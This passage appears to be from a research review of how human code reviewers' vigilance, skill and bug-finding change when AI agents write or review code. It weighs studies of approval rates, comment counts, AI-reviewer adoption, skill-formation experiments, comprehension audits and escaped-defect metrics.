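A company-wide average can change because different people are reviewing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Habituation at the Gate* by following the same 400 people over time. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents in public GitHub repositories, and together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

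Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the second half and 28% approved less often. The change is larger if each person's reviews are split chronologically into ten equal parts.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
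| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that the agents deserved more trust (calibrated reliance). They may have had growing backlogs, which delayed their reviews but ended in approval. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting the code less after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. The people whose approval rate rose most also tended to have the largest fall in comments (a correlation of −0.56).

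However, approvals carry fewer comments than other reviews, because a satisfied reviewer has less to say. If approvals carried no comments at all, the other 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth would have averaged 1.40 comments each. At that rate, the last tenth, in which 57.6% of reviews were not approvals, would have averaged 0.81 comments per review. The actual figure was 0.79, so the rise in approvals could explain nearly the whole fall in comments. If approvals carried half as many comments as other reviews, the rise in approvals would explain about two-fifths of the fall. Comparing approvals only with earlier approvals, and other reviews only with earlier reviews that were not approvals, would show how much of the fall remains.

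The approval rate has a separate problem because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who submits three reviews with comments before approving a pull request has an approval rate of 25%. If the reviewer later groups the same comments into two reviews before approving, the rate rises to 33%, although the code has received the same scrutiny.

The largest gap is that the study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had fewer problems to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that all four of the main agents in their study received updates during 2025. They offer three pieces of evidence that something else was happening:

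- The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so later ones were probably not much simpler. But size says little about how many bugs a change contains.
- In a model with both, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But the two rise together for each person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which makes them hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions.
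- Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone. But if agents' code improved and people's code didn't, approval rates would have diverged in the same way.

The evidence on workload is also ambiguous. The median time from opening a pull request to a person's review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that pull requests waited longer while people spent less time inspecting them. The data show the longer wait, but nobody measured how long people spent inspecting the pull requests.

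The study is about AI as an author, but many of these reviewers probably also saw AI reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of pull requests and reports that an AI agent had also reviewed three-quarters of the agent-written pull requests that a person reviewed. If reviewers did become less careful, the cause could have been trust in the agent that wrote the code, the one that reviewed it, or both.

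### Did the comments themselves get worse?

If people were reviewing with little attention, the comments they still made might become shorter or vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, using 10,104 comments by the same 400 reviewers. They measured vocabulary variety, word predictability, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or called for an action. None of these measures declined consistently as reviewers gained experience.

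Average comment length also stayed nearly the same, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The fall in words per review in the earlier study therefore came almost entirely from people writing fewer comments, and isn't separate evidence of declining effort.

The researchers did find a change when they used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a point in space. A person's later comments were further from their earlier ones than expected by chance. But this could happen if the person moved from reviewing payment code to reviewing a website, for example. Different reviewers' comments also changed in different directions, which doesn't suggest a shared decline.

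Yu and colleagues nevertheless propose using this kind of drift to monitor habituation. Their best classifier predicted whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a person's comments. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later half". Even a perfect score would only show that comments change over time. The researchers had no record of who had become less careful, so a team shouldn't use the tool to judge its reviewers.

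### Larger changes make comments look scarcer

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also analysed review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI authorship in both periods, but their comments per 1,000 changed lines on these pull requests fell 54%, from 3.96 to 1.82. For pull requests with signs of AI authorship, which the researchers couldn't detect in early 2024, the rate was 1.44 by June 2026.

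They call this suggestive of reduced attention. Their data also allow a different calculation, of comments per reviewed pull request:

| | Lines changed per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI authorship, early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| No detected AI authorship, June 2026 | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| Detected AI authorship, June 2026 | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

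Comments fell by 24% per pull request, compared with 54% per line. Roughly two-thirds of the per-line drop comes from pull requests getting larger. The gap between the two kinds of author also disappears when comments are counted per pull request, since both received about 1.1 in June 2026.

Neither way of counting is clearly right. A larger change usually has more places where bugs could occur, so the same number of comments could mean that people checked each part less closely. But the line count includes generated files, which people have little reason to read. A reviewer also needs only one comment to reject a flawed design, however many lines it affects. A team should look at both figures and compare changes of similar size.

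A project's review rate also depends on who writes the changes. Bodkin and colleagues separated out accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, many of them probably with the help of automation. These accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. By June 2026, people reviewed only about 20% of these accounts' changes. A few such accounts can lower a project's overall rate even if people review everyone else's work as carefully as before.

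### What changed when maintainers began using an AI reviewer

An early study of AI review in a company found no clear fall in human comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined three software projects at the appliance maker Beko, which had introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Human comments averaged 0.31 per pull request before the AI reviewer arrived and 0.28 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

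That average combines three projects with different results. Comments per pull request rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in one project, fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in another, and barely changed in the third. The study doesn't establish why. A team that looks only at its overall average could miss a sharp fall in one group. One Beko developer worried that colleagues would ignore other problems because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That would be an error of omission, but the study didn't count how often it happened.

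The best field evidence on current AI reviewers comes from GitHub's introduction of Copilot reviews in 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers of open-source projects who began using Copilot reviews with 1,902 who didn't. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The adopters started in different months, so the researchers could compare each adopter's change over time with the change among maintainers who hadn't yet started.

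After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. This doesn't look like people withdrawing from review. Human-written pull requests also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines, so there were more comments on less code. But the researchers define the comment measure as review comments on pull requests that the maintainer checked, so it could include Copilot's comments. If it does, the number of human comments could have stayed the same or fallen.

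The extra workload is easier to interpret. Submissions by people jumped in the first month and later fell below the level in the comparison group, while submissions by automated accounts kept growing. Xu and colleagues suggest that fast, predictable feedback encouraged people to submit more at first. An AI reviewer could therefore make human reviewers busier, and a team could mistake the resulting rushed reviews for complacency.

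Human-written pull requests with a Copilot review also merged slightly faster than those without one, while pull requests from automated accounts merged more slowly. The speedup shrank as changes got larger, possibly because large changes still needed a person's attention. A faster merge may mean either that Copilot helped the author fix problems early or that the maintainer looked less carefully.

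The maintainers also chose when to start using Copilot. Some may have started because they expected a busy period, and their workload might have risen anyway. The method adjusts for lasting differences between maintainers and for trends that affect everyone, but not for a change in one person's circumstances in the month they start using Copilot.

### Five log measures and what they miss

Teams can easily get approval rates, comment counts, review times, silent approvals and approval streaks from their own logs. A heavier workload can change all five in the same way that a loss of vigilance would.

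| Measure | What it misses | How people can game it | Effect of a heavier workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether the code deserved approval | Request a trivial change before approving | Rises if people approve changes to clear a backlog |
| Comment count | Whether a comment identifies a real bug | Add minor comments | Falls per pull request |
| Review time | How closely the person was reading | Leave the page open | The wait gets longer and the reading shorter |
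| Silent approvals | Careful reading that found nothing wrong | Write "looks good" | Rise |
| Approval streaks | Whether there was anything to object to | Object to something trivial now and then | Get longer if people raise fewer objections |

#### Comment counts

People can comment more without reviewing more closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human-written ones, and interprets this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. But some comments people write on agents' pull requests are instructions, such as telling the agent to fix a failing test. Duma and colleagues found that such instructions made up 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with under 2% on human-written ones in the same repositories.

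Reviewers can also write fewer comments for good reasons. An experienced reviewer may explain a mistake at length to a junior colleague but see no point in explaining it to a machine. One developer told Rahman and colleagues, "I stopped writing long educational comments" on pull requests that look like unedited AI output. Mentoring may suffer, but the developer could still be finding every bug.

A bigger problem is that most comments aren't about bugs, so the total hardly depends on how many bugs people find. In the earlier example, 3 of every 100 pull requests still contain a bug after the AI review, and a colleague finds half of those bugs. At the 2026 rate of 1.1 comments per pull request, colleagues write 110 comments on those 100 pull requests, and only one or two point out a bug that the AI missed. If colleagues stopped finding these bugs but commented on everything else as before,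 the count would fall by less than 2%.

#### Review time

Many studies of review time measure how long a pull request stays open, which is mostly waiting. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) notes that the review tool Gerrit, for example, didn't record how long people spent reviewing a change. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes two measures at Meta that are more precise. One covers only the time when a change is under review or waiting for review, and the other covers how long people spend viewing it.

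Viewing time is the better sign of attention, but a short viewing time doesn't always mean a careless review. If an AI summary helps a reviewer understand a change in ten minutes instead of twenty, the shorter time is a benefit. It is more worrying if a reviewer approves a 600-line change after viewing it for 40 seconds. A team can look for such cases, although the reviewer may have read the code elsewhere, such as in an editor.

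#### Silent approvals

A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may have read it carefully or not at all. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies of agent-written pull requests that merged without comments, and neither found that code quality explained the lack of comments. This is a reason not to assume that the code was good when reviewers don't comment, but it doesn't show that they didn't read it.

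It is also risky to assume that a comment means a careful review. He and colleagues call a review "substantive" if it includes any comment written by a person, which would cover an approval that says only "thanks". If a manager starts counting silent approvals, people can avoid being counted by typing two words. A better check would be to have someone read a random sample of comments and count how many raise a specific problem.

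#### Approval streaks

Yu and colleagues recommend "streak audits", in which a second person inspects changes after a reviewer has approved many in a row. But long streaks are normal when bugs are rare. In the example above, 3 of every 100 pull requests still contain a bug when the colleague sees them. The table shows how likely a run of approvals is if reviewers object only to bugs and bugs occur at random.

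| Reviewer | Chance of approving the next 20 | Chance of approving the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every remaining bug | 54% | 5% |
| Finds half of them | 74% | 22% |
| Never looks | 100% | 100% |

An alarm after 20 approvals in a row would usually go off even for a perfect reviewer. An alarm after 100 would be more informative, but at five reviews a week it would take almost five months to flag someone who had stopped reading. It would also flag many reviewers who catch half of the bugs, which may be as well as anyone can do on bugs the AI missed. Reviewers also object to design and style, so someone who finds no bugs can still avoid long streaks. A streak can be a reason to inspect some of the approved changes, but the evidence has to come from that inspection.

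### Separating workload from misplaced trust

Reviewers who have too much to read may miss as many bugs as those who trust the AI too much, but the two groups need different remedies. Overloaded reviewers need fewer pull requests or more time. More time helps those who trust the AI too much only if they use it to check what the AI might have missed.

The pressure on reviewers can be severe. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% and lines per human-submitted change rose by 106%. Some reviewers there belong to groups with thousands of pending reviews. Meta now uses automated review for many low- and medium-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people.

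This kind of routing also affects how to interpret the logs. If easy pull requests no longer reach people, the remaining ones should take longer to review and attract more comments. If average review time and comment counts stay flat, human reviewers may be looking less closely at each difficult pull request. A team should therefore compare pull requests of similar risk and size from before and after it introduces routing.

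Comparing the same reviewer's busy and quiet weeks can also help distinguish workload from misplaced trust. If viewing time and the number of specific comments recover when the queue is short, workload is a likely explanation. If they stay low, misplaced trust becomes more plausible, although a habit formed under pressure could also last into quieter weeks. The comparison works only if the code changes are similar, because quiet weeks may bring simpler code.

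A team with no comparison group could also easily mistake a wider trend for an effect of its AI reviewer. The change Awan found, for example, happened in repositories without coding agents too.

The most useful thing a team can get from its logs is a list of real bugs that people found after the AI reviewer had missed them, though someone has to read the comments to compile it. The number of bugs on the list is the numerator of the catch rate on AI misses. The denominator, the total number of bugs the AI missed, isn't in the logs. If reviewers found four such bugs last quarter, that is a good result if the AI missed five but a poor one if it missed thirty.

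## Do developers lose the ability to find bugs, and how can that be tested?

Review logs record what people did with the AI reviewer available, but they may be able to find more bugs without it than those logs suggest. To find out whether reviewers have lost an ability, a team has to test them without the AI and compare their results with earlier ones. Most of the research that people cite as evidence of lost skill instead tested how well developers learn a new skill or how well they know code they have just produced.

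### Learning a skill and keeping one

Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one. The same person can do both, since a developer with ten years of Python experience is still a beginner with an unfamiliar library. Fan measures change by comparing what a person can do without AI before a period of AI use (K₀) and after it (K₁). If K₁ is lower than K₀, the person has lost ability.

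Suppose two reviewers each find 40% of the bugs in a test without AI. One found 60% two years ago and has got worse. The other found 20% two years ago, just after leaving university, and has improved, though perhaps by less than they would have without AI. A single test wouldn't reveal this difference. Showing that AI held the second reviewer back would also require comparing them with similar beginners who learned without it.

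### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on developers. According to a summary by Anthropic, which published the study, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with it. The first was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

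Half the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz they had known was coming, without using AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though reports often call it "17% lower".

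Shen and Tamkin found that using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, with the largest gap on debugging questions. They suspect this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This matters for code review because much of the job is finding faults.

Scores also varied widely with how people used the AI.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
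|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The lowest scores came from people who had the AI debug or check their work, which is the closest of the six styles to relying on an AI reviewer. But only four people worked this way, and participants chose their own style. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment establishes the average effect of having the AI, while the comparison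 between styles is only descriptive. People who were struggling may have relied on the AI more.

The experiment shows weaker learning, but it can't show that skills decay, because participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. They had at least a year of Python experience, but the experiment didn't measure whether their Python skills got worse, and 35 minutes with an assistant would be unlikely to damage them. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

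A later paper, *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites the experiment as evidence that core engineering skills are eroding, and compares this to people losing their sense of direction after years of using GPS. Developers' skills may well fade in that way, but a study of beginners doesn't show it.

Whether AI weakens learning seems to depend a great deal on how people use it and what it is set up to give them. Fan reviews a trial in which high-school students practised maths with an AI tutor and then did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had the tutor. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable deficit. In another trial, access to an assistant raised students' later unaided scores.

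### Knowing the code one has just produced

A developer can also keep all their skills and still not know a particular piece of code. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this in *More Code, Less Understanding?* with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with AI and one without, in random order, and had up to 75 minutes for each. A language model then wrote questions about the participant's code, such as which part of a game calculates its total duration. Participants could look at the code while answering but could not use AI.

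Students completed far more of the task with AI, with a median score of 84 out of 100 compared with 35 without it. But they answered a median of 87.5% of the questions correctly with AI, compared with 100% without it. After adjusting for experience, task and other factors, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). The drop was much larger on the task where the AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. Students averaged 55% on the questions with AI and 93% without it, though only about a dozen students did this task.

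The researchers call what they measured "code ownership". The same people did better on the code they wrote themselves that day, so it is not a lasting skill. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 54 students who built a website. Those who used a coding agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot and assembled the code themselves, and they were not prepared to extend it without the agent.

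These results matter to reviewers because the people who write code are supposed to answer reviewers' questions about it. If the developer who wrote the invoice function can't say why it retries without a limit, the reviewer has to work that out alone.

### Does AI review build reviewers' skill or undermine it?

Practitioners claim both that AI improves reviewers' skills and that it weakens them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, then manually built a causal theory from them with 26 factors and 67 links between those factors. In one link, AI-assisted review increases reviewers' skill because the AI handles routine faults and leaves people free to think about intent and design. In others, shallow reviews give people less chance to learn, and spending less time coding weakens the skills that reviewing depends on.

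Skill seems to mean different things in the positive and negative links. Agarwal and colleagues explain the positive link by describing a reviewer who gets more done in the same time with the tool, while the negative links are about what the reviewer can do without it. A reviewer's results with the AI could therefore improve while the share of bugs they catch alone falls. The theory also contains a loop in which shallow reviews weaken skill and weaker skill makes later reviews less effective.

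Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. They base it on arguments by people who chose to post about the subject, some of whom sell review tools, so the number of documents is weak evidence of which link is stronger.

Interviews point to a related risk for beginners. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight people about to enter software engineering in South Korea and six senior engineers. The paper describes seniors giving AI the small bug fixes and routine coding that juniors used to learn from. If this is common, a team could run short of skilled reviewers even if no existing reviewer got worse.

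### Has anyone followed experienced reviewers?

No published study appears to have repeatedly tested what share of bugs experienced reviewers can find unaided as they work with AI over months or years. Among the closest, Yu and colleagues followed 400 reviewers, and He and colleagues followed the same developers for 28 months, but both teams used records of everyday work and did not test how many bugs people could find alone.

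*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. One said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Others said they were spending more time checking AI output. The first developer had come to trust the tools more, but may still have been able to check their output as well as before.

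The claim that experienced reviewers are losing their skill rests mainly on argument and on research in other fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that overseeing AI weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. Studies of airline pilots make that plausible, though developers who still write and debug code stay more in practice.

### Review sessions without the AI

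A team can test for lost ability by switching off every AI tool and asking reviewers to look for bugs the team already knows about. Results with the AI on can't replace this test because they may overstate what reviewers can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. They did worse on their own afterwards than their performance with the AI suggested.

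To measure ability rather than everyday attention, the team should tell reviewers that some of the changes contain bugs and give them plenty of time. If reviewers still miss bugs they would once have found, more effort won't fix the problem. The set should include changes without bugs, so that the team can count false alarms, and the number of bugs should vary, so that reviewers don't stop when they reach the number they expect. Someone also has to make sure that reviewers don't use AI during the test. Martin-Lopez and colleagues had experimenters in the room and still had to exclude two participants who used AI when they weren't supposed to.

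#### How often to test

No study establishes how often to test reviewers. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) shows that repeated tests are practical. Its 44 students looked for planted faults in four weekly sessions, and 41 completed a fifth session three weeks later. But those sessions were meant to teach debugging, and a team that tests its reviewers every week would be giving them practice when it wants to study what happens without it. Testing about every three months is a reasonable compromise, since pilots' memory for procedures declined measurably after four months without flying.

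Small teams can detect only large changes in how many bugs reviewers catch. If 20 reviewers each look for five bugs, a session produces 100 attempts. Two such sessions, one before and one after, are just enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 390 attempts before and 390 after, or four sessions each. These figures are optimistic because they treat each reviewer's five attempts as independent.

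#### Controlling for difficulty

If reviewers are tested in January and July, and the January bugs are easier, they will seem to have got worse. Matching the two sets of bugs by size, language and type of fault helps, but bugs that look alike can still differ in difficulty. It is safer to give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers set A in January and set B in July, and give the other half the sets in reverse order. Suppose people find 60% of the bugs in set A and 50% of those in set B. If everyone did A first, the catch rate would fall by 10 percentage points even if nobody had lost any skill. If half the reviewers did B first, the average would be 55% both times. The reviewers also need to avoid discussing the bugs between sessions, or each half will know what to look for in July.

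The sets should also include technology that reviewers learned before they had AI and technology they learned with it. Otherwise, failure to learn a new skill could look like loss of an old one. Suppose a team moves its code to the Python library Trio, and its reviewers never learn it properly. Their catch rate would fall year after year, even though they could still find bugs in ordinary Python as well as before. If they do well on the old technology and badly on the new, the team needs to train them in the new library.

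#### Controlling for practice

People get better at a test by taking it, so practice could hide a real decline in their ability to find bugs. In the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, participants completed about 9 points more of the task in their second session than in their first, and answered each question about 16% faster.

The team can measure how much practice raises scores by randomly choosing some reviewers to take the test only in the second round. For example, one group might find 50% of the bugs in both January and July, while reviewers taking the test for the first time in July find only 45%. Practice would then have raised the first group's July score by about 5 points, and without it their score would have fallen to 45%.

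#### The first session after removing the AI

A reviewer who normally starts from the AI's summary may do badly in the first session without it only because they have to rebuild their own routine, such as reading the tests first or tracing each input. Their score could also be too high, because they may try harder than usual in a special session with a colleague watching. The drop without the AI in the Polish colonoscopy study could also have come from either a passing habit or lost skill.

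Holding three sessions over two weeks would help show whether reviewers have lost skill. A catch rate that starts low but recovers by the third session suggests a habit or being slightly out of practice. If it stays low, lost skill is more likely, particularly if reviewers spent as long on the code as they used to. The first result is still worth keeping because it shows how reviewers would perform on the day the AI reviewer goes down.

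### Comprehension audits

Testing whether people understand the changes they are responsible for is another option. Bodkin and colleagues set out a detailed procedure in October 2026, designed for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues for a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty, with regular checks that people complete without AI. The procedure works as follows:

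1. **Selection.** Independent auditors follow the company's work and pick a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. It may span many pull requests. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, design documents and test results before they tell anyone. The people responsible then get only short notice, so that they can't cram.
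3. **Oral examination.** In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why it has that design and how it fails. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.
4. **Grading.** The contribution passes, passes on condition that the team fixes particular gaps, or fails. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
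5. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until auditors have verified that the team understands it. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release. Teams can appeal to a review board, and the results don't count in anyone's performance review.

The standard depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
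| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and the process and decisions behind it |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally, which nobody in the field can fully explain |

Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many random audits a company needs. If a quarter of its contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a general loss of understanding but poor at finding an occasional lapse.

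Nobody has tried the procedure yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. The procedure would also need changes before a software team could use it to check reviewers. A contribution can pass if at least one of the people responsible can answer each question, so a well-informed author could answer them all even if the approver had barely read the change. A team could instead pick a recently merged pull request at random and question the approver alone for ten minutes. If the team waits more than a few days, it will be testing memory.

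### Explaining a change and finding its faults

A reviewer can understand a change and still miss what is wrong with it. The colleague who approves the invoice function may correctly explain that it reads the Retry-After header, waits that number of seconds and tries again. That is accurate when the header is present, but to find the bug, the colleague has to think of the case where it is missing. If an auditor asks "What happens if the header is missing?", the colleague may answer correctly at once, but only after the auditor has identified the case for them.

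Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured both understanding and bug-finding. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program with an AI chatbot and another without. The researchers then planted four bugs in each of these programs, plus five in a program the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the bugs without help. Participants didn't know about this test when they wrote the code.

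| Code | Bugs found | Average time spent | Places wrongly marked as bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 3 of 127 marks |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 4 of 116 marks |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 17 of 134 marks |

Before searching for bugs, participants rated how well they understood the code they had written. The median rating was 5 out of 5 both with and without AI, yet they then missed a fifth of the bugs in the AI-assisted code. Understanding did help, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per bug found. But a team that relied on its reviewers' ratings of their own understanding would have seen little difference between code written with and without AI.

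Participants attributed 59% of the bugs they caught in their own code to remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with AI. Someone reviewing a colleague's pull request usually has no earlier version of the new code to remember, so the program participants had never seen is the closest match to code review. They found the fewest bugs and raised the most false alarms in that program.

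Oertel and colleagues used programs so short that most people could understand all of them, and the gap between understanding code and detecting bugs may differ in a large codebase. Still, a team that wants to know whether its reviewers can find bugs should test that directly. It could end a comprehension audit by giving the approver a second version of the same change, with one new fault in it, and asking what is wrong.

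## Can escaped defects show that reviewers have become less careful?

Testing reviewers without the AI shows what they can find when they try. Escaped defects are the bugs they missed in ordinary work, and many teams already record these in an issue tracker. If the number rises, reviewers may have become less careful, or developers may have written more code or buggier code. Reviewers can also become much less careful without the number rising.

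### Four measures of what gets through

The simplest measure is a count of escaped defects. Three other measures divide one count by another.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects | Defects found after merge or release | 15 |
| Defect removal efficiency | Defects removed before release ÷ all defects eventually found | 85 ÷ 100 = 85% |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that cause a failure needing repair ÷ all deployments | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% |
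| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone later undoes ÷ all merged changes | 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% |

A deployment puts a new version of the software into service. Some teams also track a rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that unplanned deployments usually outnumber outright failures, so the rework rate counts some problems that the change failure rate misses.

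The same bug can affect these measures differently. The faulty invoice function becomes an escaped defect as soon as someone finds the endless loop. It raises the change failure rate only if someone connects the outage to a deployment three weeks earlier. It probably never affects the revert rate, because by then other code depends on the function and the team will repair it instead of removing it.

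Defect removal efficiency comes closest to the team's catch rate, though it also counts bugs that tests catch. It is easy to inflate with trivial defects. If the AI reviewer starts reporting unused variables and the team logs 100 of them as removed defects, efficiency rises from 85% to 92.5%, although the same 15 bugs escape. A team can avoid this by counting only defects above a fixed severity.

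### Careful and careless reviewers can produce the same count

The team catch-rate formula also gives the number of defects that escape. As before, a is the AI reviewer's catch rate and h is the human reviewer's catch rate on AI misses:

escaped defects = defects written × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

| Situation | Defects written | a | h | Escaped defects | Defect removal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
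| Starting point | 100 | 70% | 50% | 15 | 85% |
| Better AI reviewer, people find nothing | 100 | 85% | 0% | 15 | 85% |
| Twice as much code, people as careful as before | 200 | 70% | 50% | 30 | 85% |
| Same amount of code, people find nothing | 100 | 70% | 0% | 30 | 70% |

In the second row, human reviewers have stopped contributing, but the better AI reviewer exactly makes up for them. The number of escaped defects doubles in both of the last two rows, but the human reviewers are to blame only in the fourth.

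Volume does sometimes change this much. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled. Defect removal efficiency adjusts for volume, so it distinguishes the last two rows of the table but not the first two. Dividing escaped defects by the number of changes has the same limitation, and it also misleads if each change contains more bugs than before.

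A team could rearrange the formula to calculate h, but it would need to know how many defects the AI reviewer missed. If 15 defects escaped and the AI missed between 20 and 40, h could be anywhere from 25% to 63%. The number of misses is always uncertain because some defects never come to light.

The formula also leaves out everything else that affects escaped defects. InfoQ reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back bad releases as its volume grew. Better tests let fewer defects escape, while better monitoring helps people notice more of those that do. A team that makes such changes while introducing an AI reviewer can't attribute a change in escaped defects to its human reviewers.

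### Do developers write more defects with AI?

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared 806 repositories that had added Cursor's configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar repositories that had not. It measured quality mainly with static analysis, in which a program looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

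Adopting Cursor raised the number of warnings by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%, compared with what the researchers would have expected without it. Projects also added code much faster for the first two months, but then the gain disappeared. Growth in the codebase explained most of the extra warnings. In a second analysis that took codebase size into account, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still made code about 9% more complex.

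This supports the idea that AI adds possible bugs by adding more code. But a warning can be a false alarm, or can point to untidy code that works. The researchers didn't measure how many bugs reached users or how carefully anyone reviewed the changes. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to the normal practice of the time.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, that carried explicit signs of AI authorship. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to find the issues it introduced, then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there.

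Most of these issues wouldn't cause a failure. About 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. Another 6% were correctness issues and 5% security issues. The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced more correctness and security issues than they removed.

The researchers did not compare these commits with human-written ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. We therefore can't tell from the 22.7% whether AI-written problems last longer than other problems. The researchers also counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted the whole file for another reason.

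The survival rate may not be typical either. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand. They found that about 86% were real and that the automated method had correctly judged survival for about 85%. Their accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, about twice the overall share. This may be because a few commits lowered the overall rate by introducing huge numbers of issues that soon disappeared.

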